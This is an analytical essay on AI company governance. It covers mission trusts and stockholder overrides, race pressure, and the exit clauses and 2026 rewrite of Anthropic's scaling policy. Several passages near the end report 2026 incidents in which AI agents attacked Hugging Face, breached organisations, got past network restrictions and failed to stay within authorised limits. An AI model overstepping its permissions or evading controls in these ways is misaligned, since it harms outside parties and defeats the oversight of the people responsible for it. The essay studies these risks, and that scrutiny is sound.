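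Investors can instead accept the cost of the mission in return for a lower price. Suppose they expect the Larkfield trustees' safety decisions to cost $8 billion over the years, so they value the company at $92 billion rather than $100 billion. The lower price compensates them in advance. If they also hold a kill switch that everyone expects them never to use, they can later end the trust and keep the $8 billion. The more the trustees are willing to sacrifice for safety, the bigger the discount, and the more investors gain by removing them.

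## The case against an override under race pressure

Stockholders gain most from an override when the guardians' restraint costs them most. At an AI company, this is likely to happen when a rival is about to overtake it. Race pressure is the incentive to drop a costly restraint because rivals do not follow it. Opponents of override routes expect stockholders to use them in response to this pressure, rather than because the guardians have failed.

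A mission safeguard changes little when a company is under little race pressure. If Larkfield's next model is six months ahead of anyone else's, the company has time for ninety days of tests and might run them without a rule. The rule starts to matter when a rival plans to launch next week and take customers who won't come back, which is also when the stockholders would most want to get rid of it.

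Stockholders have this incentive whether or not the trustees are right. Suppose that in a quiet month the trustees wrongly block a minor update, which costs stockholders $50 million. Later, during a race, they rightly block a dangerous model, which costs stockholders $5 billion. Stockholders who follow their own interests will probably overturn the correct decision and let the mistake stand, since $50 million is hardly worth the trouble of a supermajority vote. The safeguard would then be captured by the interests that the founders wanted to restrain.

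This kind of capture doesn't require bad faith. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Someone who believes this and also thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals can sincerely see a long delay as a threat to the mission. People at rival companies may believe the same about their own companies.

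This argument is incomplete because guardians also make expensive mistakes, as OpenAI's directors may have done in November 2023, and stockholders would overturn those too. If most of the guardians' expensive decisions are mistakes, an override could do more good than harm even in a race. Nobody knows whether most of them are mistakes, because there are only three companies to study.

### Stein-Perlman's doubts about Anthropic's trust

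Stein-Perlman raised a similar worry about Anthropic on his blog, AI Lab Watch, before he obtained the company's charter. He argued that the public information was consistent with the trustees probably losing their powers if they did anything stockholders disliked. He added that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google at the time, might control much of the stock. If two investors held 30% each, they would need only another 15% to reach a 75% threshold.

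He also took Anthropic's silence about the size of the supermajority as a sign that the terms were weak, because he could hardly imagine how else publishing the percentages would hurt the company. This inference is shaky, because companies often keep contracts private out of habit or because an investor asked them to. After reading the charter, he wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that finding nothing worse was "a small positive update", but he still could not tell who held the votes.

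Stein-Perlman accepted that somebody should perhaps have power over Anthropic's trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, or simply to appease investors. But he complained that the company used the trust to reassure the public without showing that the trustees could defy the stockholders.

The listing has since changed who the few large holders are, and four of the seven founders can now direct a majority of the general vote. If thezvi is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, Amazon and Google no longer matter much to an override, but the decision may rest with even fewer people.

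The founders have different motives from a large investor. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's filing described them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the arrangement insulates them from market forces. Fried and Reiter noted before the listing that founders willing to sacrifice returns could make it harder for other investors to use the kill switch. The founders now have a majority of the general vote, so they can protect the trustees far better than they could then.

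But the founders also run a company in a race, and being insulated from stockholders does not protect them from pressure from rivals. The founders' votes protect the trustees only while the founders agree with them, or at least tolerate them. A founder who thinks a delay will hand the lead to a less careful company has a reason, unrelated to the share price, to overrule the trustees.

### How an override can work without a vote

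Stein-Perlman also observed that stockholders might never have to use their power, because the threat alone could stop the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. In the earlier example, Larkfield's trustees would block a dangerous model only if they saw less than a 30% chance of losing their power. In a quiet market, they might put the chance at 10%. When a rival is about to launch, blocking the model costs stockholders far more, so the chance might rise to 60% and the trustees would let the model through.

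Trustees may hold back from using their power for honest reasons. They believe they are giving up one good decision now to protect more valuable ones later. But if the race continues, they will face the next dangerous model under the same pressure and with the same reason to wait. If they keep waiting for a more important case, they may never use their power.

An override can deter trustees from blocking launches even if nobody ever calls a vote to use it. Suppose a company called Larkfield releases twenty models in five years. Without the override, its trustees would have blocked four of them, but with it they block none. Outsiders see twenty approved launches and an unused override, which is also what they would see if all twenty models had been safe.

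Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's kill switch to go unused because it discourages unreasonable trustees, while Stein-Perlman's argument implies that it could go unused because it discourages reasonable ones as well. Disuse would therefore be consistent with both the supporters' and the critics' views. In lecture slides, the legal scholar Gadinis (2026) describes the trust as machinery that "has never been stress-tested." It would be more informative if the trustees openly blocked a profitable launch and kept their power despite stockholders' objections.

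### Why a higher cost or a larger vote may not help

Founders who foresee this problem might try to make the override harder to use. In the earlier Larkfield example, a cost of 5 let through the hospital fix, worth 10, and blocked a self-serving early release worth 4 to the stockholders. Now suppose a rival is about to launch, and the early release is worth 12 because it would win customers who would otherwise go to the rival.

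| Cost of using the override | Justified change, worth 10 | Self-serving change in quiet times, worth 4 | Self-serving change in a race, worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Happens | Does not happen | Happens |
| 11 | Does not happen | Does not happen | Happens |
| 13 | Does not happen | Does not happen | Does not happen |

At a cost of 5, both changes now go through. Raising the cost to 11 is worse, because it blocks the hospital fix but still allows the rushed launch. A cost of 13 stops every change, including the rushed launch, so the founders might as well have no override.

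The extra 8 that the stockholders gain comes from the rival's lost sales, so the public as a whole gains nothing from it. The rushed launch brings a real gain of 4 and sets the mission back by 10, for a net harm of 6. If one change of each kind comes up and each use of the override wastes 5, the total is 10 − 6 − 5 − 5 = −6, which is worse than the 0 from having no override. An override that wasted nothing would score +4, but only because the example assumes modest harm. If the rushed model set the mission back by 30, the same override would score −16.

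A race might also make the justified change more valuable. If its value rose from 10 to 18, a cost of 15 would again allow that change and block the other. But the founders have to set the cost before they know how intense the race will be, and a cost of 15 would block the hospital fix when race pressure is low.

The founders could instead make the cost of abandoning the mission grow with the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, discusses a cheap form of debt that converts into shares if a company's founders abandon its mission. The new shares would dilute those of existing stockholders, giving them a reason to keep the mission. A 5% dilution would deter them from a change that raised the company's value by 4%, but not from one that raised it by 12%. The chapter adds that few investors may want to buy such debt.

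A larger supermajority has a similar weakness. Suppose Larkfield has eight equal stockholders, and each has a 30% chance of supporting a harmful release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least six of them support it is only about 1%, and the chance that at least seven do is about 0.1%. But a rival's launch threatens all eight investments. If they all react the same way, the chance that the vote passes is 30%, whether the charter requires six, seven or eight votes.

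Real stockholders will fall somewhere in between. A fund that also owns shares in the rival gains little when Larkfield takes the rival's customers, so it might vote against a rushed launch. A high threshold could be useful if such funds held enough votes to block the override.

Costs and votes measure how much stockholders want a change and how widely they agree on it. In a race, a self-serving change can score highly on both. To distinguish it from the hospital fix, somebody has to examine the reason for the change, for instance by checking whether the new model closes the flaw that criminals are using.

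That person would need considerable technical knowledge. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that outside directors can often match the knowledge of a company's founders, who have spent months or years on the particular problem. He warns that outsiders who distrust the founders may block a safe product even when the founders' advice is correct. An outsider who trusts them too readily could approve an unsafe one.

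### Whether stockholders would hold back

Fried and Reiter reply that real danger or fear of criticism may restrain stockholders. This is more convincing for an open vote than for quiet pressure. Removing the trustees a week before a launch would attract attention from journalists and regulators, but if the trustees dropped an objection after a private conversation, there would be no public event to report.

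Trustees can use public attention to their advantage by announcing their objection before stockholders act. Stockholders who then removed them would have to explain why they had ignored a specific warning. The trustees must be willing to start a public dispute with the company, and doing so might not help if the evidence of danger is too technical or too secret to publish.

### What one company's restraint achieves

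An override may also do less harm than its opponents fear, because a safeguard at only one company may achieve little. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into profitable work that companies with guardians give up. They add that engineers might take an abandoned project to a rival or start a company to develop it. They also think that holding back OpenAI now benefits the public less than it once did, because competitors have caught up with or even passed it.

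How much a rival's release weakens the case for blocking a model depends on the type of harm. Suppose Larkfield's model would help criminals write malicious software, and a rival will release an equally helpful model a month later. Blocking Larkfield's model then protects the public for about a month. But if the danger comes from a defect in Larkfield's model, such as a tendency to delete customers' files, the rival's launch does not make that model any safer, and blocking it would still prevent most of the harm.

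If three companies each drop a safeguard because the other two probably will, all three may end up taking risks that none of them wanted. They would do better to agree to wait. thezvi reports that Anthropic takes roughly this view of slowing down, in that it will accept evaluators inside the company even if other companies don't, but thinks other measures have to happen across the industry.

An agreement to wait can last only if each company believes the others will keep it. Larkfield's promise to wait is less convincing if its stockholders can end the safeguard as soon as waiting becomes expensive. An override could therefore make joint restraint harder to achieve, unless a government enforced the agreement.

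### Pressure without an override

Many critics of these safeguards think guardians will do too little even if nobody has formal power to remove them. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita made this argument soon after OpenAI's crisis. As Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports, he predicted that even creative structures would "struggle" to contain the profit motive. Fried and Reiter trace his prediction to the companies' need for large cash investments. He also thought a company serious about its social purpose had to restrain its executives as well as its investors.

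*GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (Levine-Schnur and Ofir, 2025) argues that companies that combine profit with a public mission lack enforceable accountability. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, the paper says that directors appointed for the public interest usually have neither stockholders' backing nor financial leverage, which makes their influence "largely symbolic."

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small stockholders. If a bidder offers a high price and plans to drop the company's social commitments, each stockholder may accept because one small holding won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore drop the commitments first. Anthropic's directors mostly don't face this pressure, because a bidder could buy every Class A share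 and still lack a majority of the general vote.

The chapter argues that the greater danger at AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who are hard to replace and hold valuable stakes in the company's future profits. Employees on ordinary salaries tend to prefer a stable company, since they may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails. Employees with shares can become rich if it succeeds, and skilled AI developers can quickly find other work if it doesn't. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Suppliers can have even more leverage. Sam Altman once said that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting off access to its servers.

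According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their stockholders and left these groups unchecked. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI in 2023 is speculative, but its argument is still relevant to Anthropic's current structure. If overruling the trust requires employees' votes, the formal override depends on one of the groups the chapter identifies as most dangerous.

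The chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record, as judged by a body like Anthropic's trust. This would give staff a reason to support cautious guardians. But such awards usually run for about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear.

Weiss focuses on how investors and founders exert pressure without a vote. Venture investors commonly pay in stages, so a company running out of money may have to accept their conditions to get the next payment. A founder whose reputation attracts staff and capital can threaten to leave. Weiss concludes that anyone analyzing control should ask who is most indispensable to the company, as well as who has the votes.

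Weiss shows with an example that even a guardian who cares only about society may give in. A start-up is about to release its first product, and an extra safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10. The investor, who doesn't care about that value, threatens to withhold all further money unless the company releases the product at once. If the company closes, the product's value to society is 0. The last column below extends the example to an investor who can replace the guardian through a kill switch.

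| Value to society without the feature, and with it | No pressure | Threat to cut off funding | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15, −5 | Not released: 0 | Not released: 0 | Released without the feature: −15 |
| −5, 5 | Released with the feature: 5 | Not released: 0 | Released without the feature: −5 |
| 5, 15 | Released with the feature: 15 | Released without the feature: 5 | Released without the feature: 5 |

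In the last row, the threat to cut off funding makes the guardian release a less safe product, because the alternative is no product at all. But the threat never makes the guardian release a product that does more harm than good, because the guardian would rather let the company close. A kill switch takes away this protection by letting the investor remove the guardian and keep the company.

An investor also has more reason to hesitate over the funding threat, since carrying it out would destroy the investor's own stake. The threat weakens as a company grows richer, whereas a kill switch would remain just as effective. Anthropic now has so much cash that no single investor could easily leave it short of money, although its suppliers could still withhold chips or computing power.

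These differences depend on the product disappearing if the company does. If the staff can take their work elsewhere, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023, the guardian can't stop a harmful product by letting the company fail. The result may then be much the same as with a kill switch, even though the charter doesn't have one.

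## What labs did with the exit clauses in their safety policies

There is no public record of anyone using a kill switch at an AI company. The nearest evidence comes from the safety policies that AI companies publish, in which they promise to hold back a dangerous model until certain protections are in place. Some of these policies contain an exit clause, which sets out when the company may do less than it promised.

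A company that keeps a promise in its safety policy can lose months of sales while its rivals carry on, and the policy's exit clauses state in advance when the company may depart from the promise. People who can override a mission safeguard are in much the same position. If race pressure would lead them to misuse the override, it would probably also lead managers to misuse exit clauses.

However, a safety policy is much easier to change than a charter. Under the policy that Anthropic published in May 2025, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees, whose consent isn't required. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of safety advisers reviews proposed changes, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive also appoints the advisers and can act without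 them, though the board can reverse the decision. Neither company needs its stockholders' consent. A company that drops its policy in a race might still keep a charter provision because nobody could gather the votes to remove it. The policies are therefore better evidence of what managers want under pressure than of what they could do if a safeguard were well protected.

### Anthropic's promise and its exit clause

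Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It requires stricter protections as models become more capable. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon needs protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic calls ASL-3. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

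By May 2025, Anthropic had spelled out what it would do if it couldn't put ASL-3 protections in place at once. It could use simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

Anthropic's exit clause was very narrow at first. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a case where a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help to stop it.

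Anthropic widened the clause in the second version of its policy, which took effect in October 2024. The clause could now apply when another developer was only about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

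Anthropic wrote its original exit clause for something close to a villain, then widened it in a footnote to cover any sufficiently careless competitor. This made the exit much easier to use before Anthropic needed it.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open up a new route. If another developer develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

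- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared, but the clause is in some ways stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already developed or released a dangerous model. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, though this minimum is low if the rival's safeguards are weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 if it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed, and no outsider would have to agree.

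OpenAI may be able to take a careless rival into account without the clause. Under the framework, its advisers are supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they assess whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make a release look more acceptable without any formal change, so OpenAI's duty to announce a change would not apply.

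OpenAI is not known to have made the public acknowledgement that the clause requires, so it has apparently never used it.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, which is closer to a general reservation than to an exception with conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

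### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, dropping its promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

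Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

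| Policy | What Anthropic would do by default | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if protections fell behind | It could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Pause if protections fell behind | It could lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections |
| February 2026 | Keep ASL-3 protections, and publish safety goals and risk assessments | It must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all comparable competitors have strong protections |

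In its new policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival. Opponents of overrides expect restraint to fail in that situation, and Anthropic has now said openly that it may not hold back.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

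Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would alarm other companies and governments, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments had also become less interested in regulation, and some of the protections planned for future models might be impossible for one company to build.

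Karnofsky (2026) gives a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and later led Anthropic's rewrite. He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. This put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models were below the thresholds. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgement.

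Anthropic's own updates suggest that the rule was close to having an effect. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model that pursues its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and the promise attached to it, and kept only a higher threshold. Anthropic did voluntarily publish a report that same day in February on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't trying to avoid the subject.

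### What the critics objected to

A commenter on Karnofsky's post called the change a broken promise. The commenter said that Anthropic employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses with the Sirens. Employees had dismissed the commenter's prediction that Anthropic would loosen its future security requirements before it had to meet them.

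Karnofsky replies in the post that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so. He also accepts that people could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. The policy's text supports him, but the commenter is complaining about what employees told people, which a footnote does little to correct. When few people notice an exit clause, the promise looks firmer than it is, and the company loses more trust when it changes course.

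Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance institute GovAI, worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause attracts a lot of attention, but publishing a report that admits high risk may attract much less. They also feared that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies since 2023, would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

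They still came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because it is honest about what the company would do. This is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but in making it they concede that a voluntary promise to pause was never likely to hold in a race.

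### Whether Anthropic used its exit or changed the rule

In the terms of the Larkfield example, Anthropic amended the rule for all later models rather than waiving it for one. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, it changed the rule in anticipation of a problem with its rivals.

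Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exit clause. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible safety plans to follow. He also expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop their promises once keeping them became inconvenient.

METR had intended such a clause as an alarm. In a 2023 post that Karnofsky quotes, it proposed that a company using the clause should tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this overestimated how clear the evidence would be. A company may spend years unable to show whether its models are safe, and if it raised the alarm during that time, it might persuade no one.

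Williams and Freund also point out that because the clause applied when Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small, a company that wanted to use it would have a reason to argue that its contribution was small even if it wasn't. OpenAI's clause has the same problem, since OpenAI itself judges whether lower safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic abandoned the central promise of its policy even though the policy had a narrow exit, which supporters of overrides argue can save a rule from being abandoned altogether. It probably did so because there was an easier way out, as with the trade clauses that Rosendorff and Milner describe. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that AI had become dangerous and then campaign for regulation, whereas rewriting the policy took a proposal and a board vote. When changing a rule is easier than using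 its exit, a company will change the rule even if it needs relief only once.

The difference in difficulty between using the exit clause and revising the policy may have been smaller in practice. Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025, so it took a year, and he rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. The exit clause also dealt only with careless rivals, while Anthropic was also struggling with thresholds it could not measure and protections it could not build. A clause that allowed extra time for protections nobody yet knew how to build might have preserved more of the old policy.

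The case therefore suggests that a narrow exit won't protect a rule if the people bound by the rule can rewrite it more easily than they can use the exit. It is much weaker evidence about a charter, where an amendment can be harder to obtain than a planned waiver.

Anthropic had also changed smaller rules when they became hard to meet. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude more kinds of insider attack. Anthropic gave sensible reasons for both changes, though a company that writes its own rules can usually find some. It said that rushing made the tests worse, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

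While some revisions loosened the policy, one in April 2026 gave Anthropic's trustees the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers.

The policy required Anthropic to consult the trustees about the February rewrite, but neither version 3.0 nor the announcement reports what they advised. They may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected and lost. Either way, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise without anyone needing to override the trust, so a mission safeguard that controls board seats does not automatically protect the policies the board approves.

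### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, both companies held back work on their models. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

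Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India links the pause to this incident, but the Associated Press links it to earlier cases in which agents probed US government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably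 stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

| What the company held back | Most likely trigger | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work without stronger controls, early August | A rule, since the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: part of its training, August | The Hugging Face attack | Publicity about the attack |
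| Anthropic: higher-risk training and outside hacking tests, August | The breaches of three organisations | Press coverage of the breaches |
| OpenAI: work with tools on its most capable models, September | The agent that got past network restrictions, or the probing of government sites | Public disclosure of the probing |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Its safety rules, and an investigation in the Senate |

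Most of these decisions followed an incident. The first decision is the best candidate for a case where a company kept to its written rule despite competition, but it also came just after an embarrassing failure at the company. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The pauses don't clearly contradict him, since most were short and seem to have had other causes. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

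OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a company can hold back in a race even when it is behind. That autumn, thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available, so OpenAI gave up a chance to catch up. But a model that ignores its limits is also a bad product, and its maker can expect lost customers, lawsuits and investigations. Companies have much less commercial reason to hold back a model that obeys its users and helps a few of them hurt strangers. The delay may also be short, because thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2.

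The pauses give some support to Karnofsky's case for flexible policies, because they show that managers with discretion sometimes use it cautiously. Anthropic stopped some of its training six months after dropping its general promise to pause. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But in these cases managers mostly paused after something had gone wrong, whereas the old promise was meant to stop a dangerous model before it did any damage.

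### Amodei's call for a joint slowdown

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and it kept that position in its prospectus. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

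The essay appeared a few days after Anthropic disclosed another hacking incident and one of its researchers resigned with a public warning, so both events may have influenced it. But it also follows the reasoning of the February rewrite. Anthropic will act alone where it can do so without falling behind, and it will accept a real slowdown only if its competitors do too.

A joint slowdown could bring back part of the old promise to pause. An appendix to the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to match strong protections if every competitor with a comparable model adopts them, and to delay its own models until it has done so. A single holdout with a comparable model would leave Anthropic free to continue. Adoption by every such competitor was still far off in the autumn of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did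 not need to slow down together, and the safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month was voluntary.

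## Who should hold the override

The people who dropped Anthropic's promise to pause were largely the people it restrained. A mission safeguard can be dropped in the same way if whoever holds the override profits from using it. A charter could give the override to investors, founders, employees, the guardians themselves or a body outside the company.

Two decisions at Larkfield help to compare the possible holders of the override. A good holder would approve an early release of the hospital fix but block the release of an untested model if the only reason for it was to beat a rival.

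| Holder | Knowledge of the models | Gain from a rushed launch | Who could capture the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Mostly what the company tells them | Large and direct | A few big stockholders, including suppliers |
| Founders | Very good | Large, in money, reputation and a lead over rivals | A majority of the founders who remain |
| Employees | Very good among those who build and test the models | Large for those who own shares | Managers, who decide on pay and dismissal |
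| Guardians | Depends on what the company shows them | No money | Anyone who can remove or reappoint them |
| Outside body | Little at first | Usually no money | Politicians, or companies that pay its costs |

### Investors

Investors have a strong reason to stop guardians from wasting money, but they know little about the models. They would probably approve the hospital fix if managers told them about it, and the rushed launch too.

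Some shareholders have other business with the company. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. A supplier like this can gain from a faster launch through both its shares and further orders. Votes in proportion to shares would give such a company more say than thousands of small investors who want only a decent return.

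Someone could also buy shares to use the override. A fund might collect enough votes to end the trust, install directors who care only about profit, wait for the price to rise and then sell. No fund could do this alone at Anthropic, where three quarters of the company would have cost more than $1 trillion at the offer price, but several funds could each do it at a company worth $2 billion.

One way to limit large holders is to count votes by the square root of the number of shares. An investor with 640,000 shares would then have 800 votes, while 1,000 employees with 100 shares each would have 10,000 votes between them. But if the investor split the shares equally among 100 shell companies, each would have 80 votes, for a total of 8,000. To prevent this, the company would need to know who really owned every share.

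### Founders and employees

Founders know the technology and the reasons for the safeguard, which makes them good judges of whether a rule has stopped serving its purpose. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020, and The Straits Times notes that they have stayed united since. Their unity protects them from outside pressure, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring than agreement among seven strangers. If they share a mistaken belief about a rival, there may be nobody in the group to correct it.

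The group can also shrink. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the special founder share normally starts to wind down only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. If three founders remain, two could therefore direct just over half of the general vote, although some of the group's decisions require more than a bare majority.

Employees see evidence that rarely reaches investors, such as whether a colleague cut a test short. But employees who own shares have much the same financial interest as investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that OpenAI's staff held valuable equity when they helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023.

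Anthropic's design deals with part of this problem. thezvi reports that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Suppose two employees each own $10 million of stock, and one pledges $8 million of it while the other pledges nothing. The one who pledged would have nearly all of their combined votes, and would personally keep little of any rise in the share price.

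An employee who has pledged stock to charity can still want its price to rise, since the charity will get more. The arrangement also gives the most say to employees with the most stock to pledge, who are likely to have joined early. Two of the founders run the company that employs them, so employees who disagree with the founders may worry about their jobs. An override that needs both groups to agree is less independent than one that needs agreement from two groups with no power over each other.

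### Guardians as holders of their own override

Guardians are well suited to granting single waivers. They don't profit from a launch, and they can attach conditions, such as allowing the hospital fix but refusing everything else in the same update. They are badly suited to deciding whether their own power should end, because a guardian who has become reckless or lazy is unlikely to recognise it.

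Trustees may also lack technical knowledge. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the people who chose the company's trustees looked for expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Standard reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. thezvi regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees could judge whether managers had followed a fair process, but they would need help to judge whether a new model had fixed the flaw that criminals were using.

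### Counting the votes

Suppose an override needs a share *v* of the total vote, and one holder has a share *h*. The holder can block it if *h* is greater than 1 − *v*. If the holder supports the override but cannot pass it alone, the fraction of everyone else's votes that it still needs is:

(*v* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

If an override needs 85% of the vote, any holder with more than 15% can block it. Three investors with 16% each would all have a veto, so the holders of the other 52% would need all three to agree. At 75%, none of the three could block an override alone, but any two could.

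A founder share with a fixed 50.1% of the vote leaves all the other voters together with 49.9%, so they can never pass anything without the founders.

| Total vote required | Everyone except the founders | Share of the other votes that the founders need | Share of the other votes that can stop the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | Cannot pass it | None | Cannot stop them |
| 75% | Cannot pass it | 24.9 ÷ 49.9, or about 50% | Just over 50% |
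| 85% | Cannot pass it | 34.9 ÷ 49.9, or about 70% | Just over 30% |

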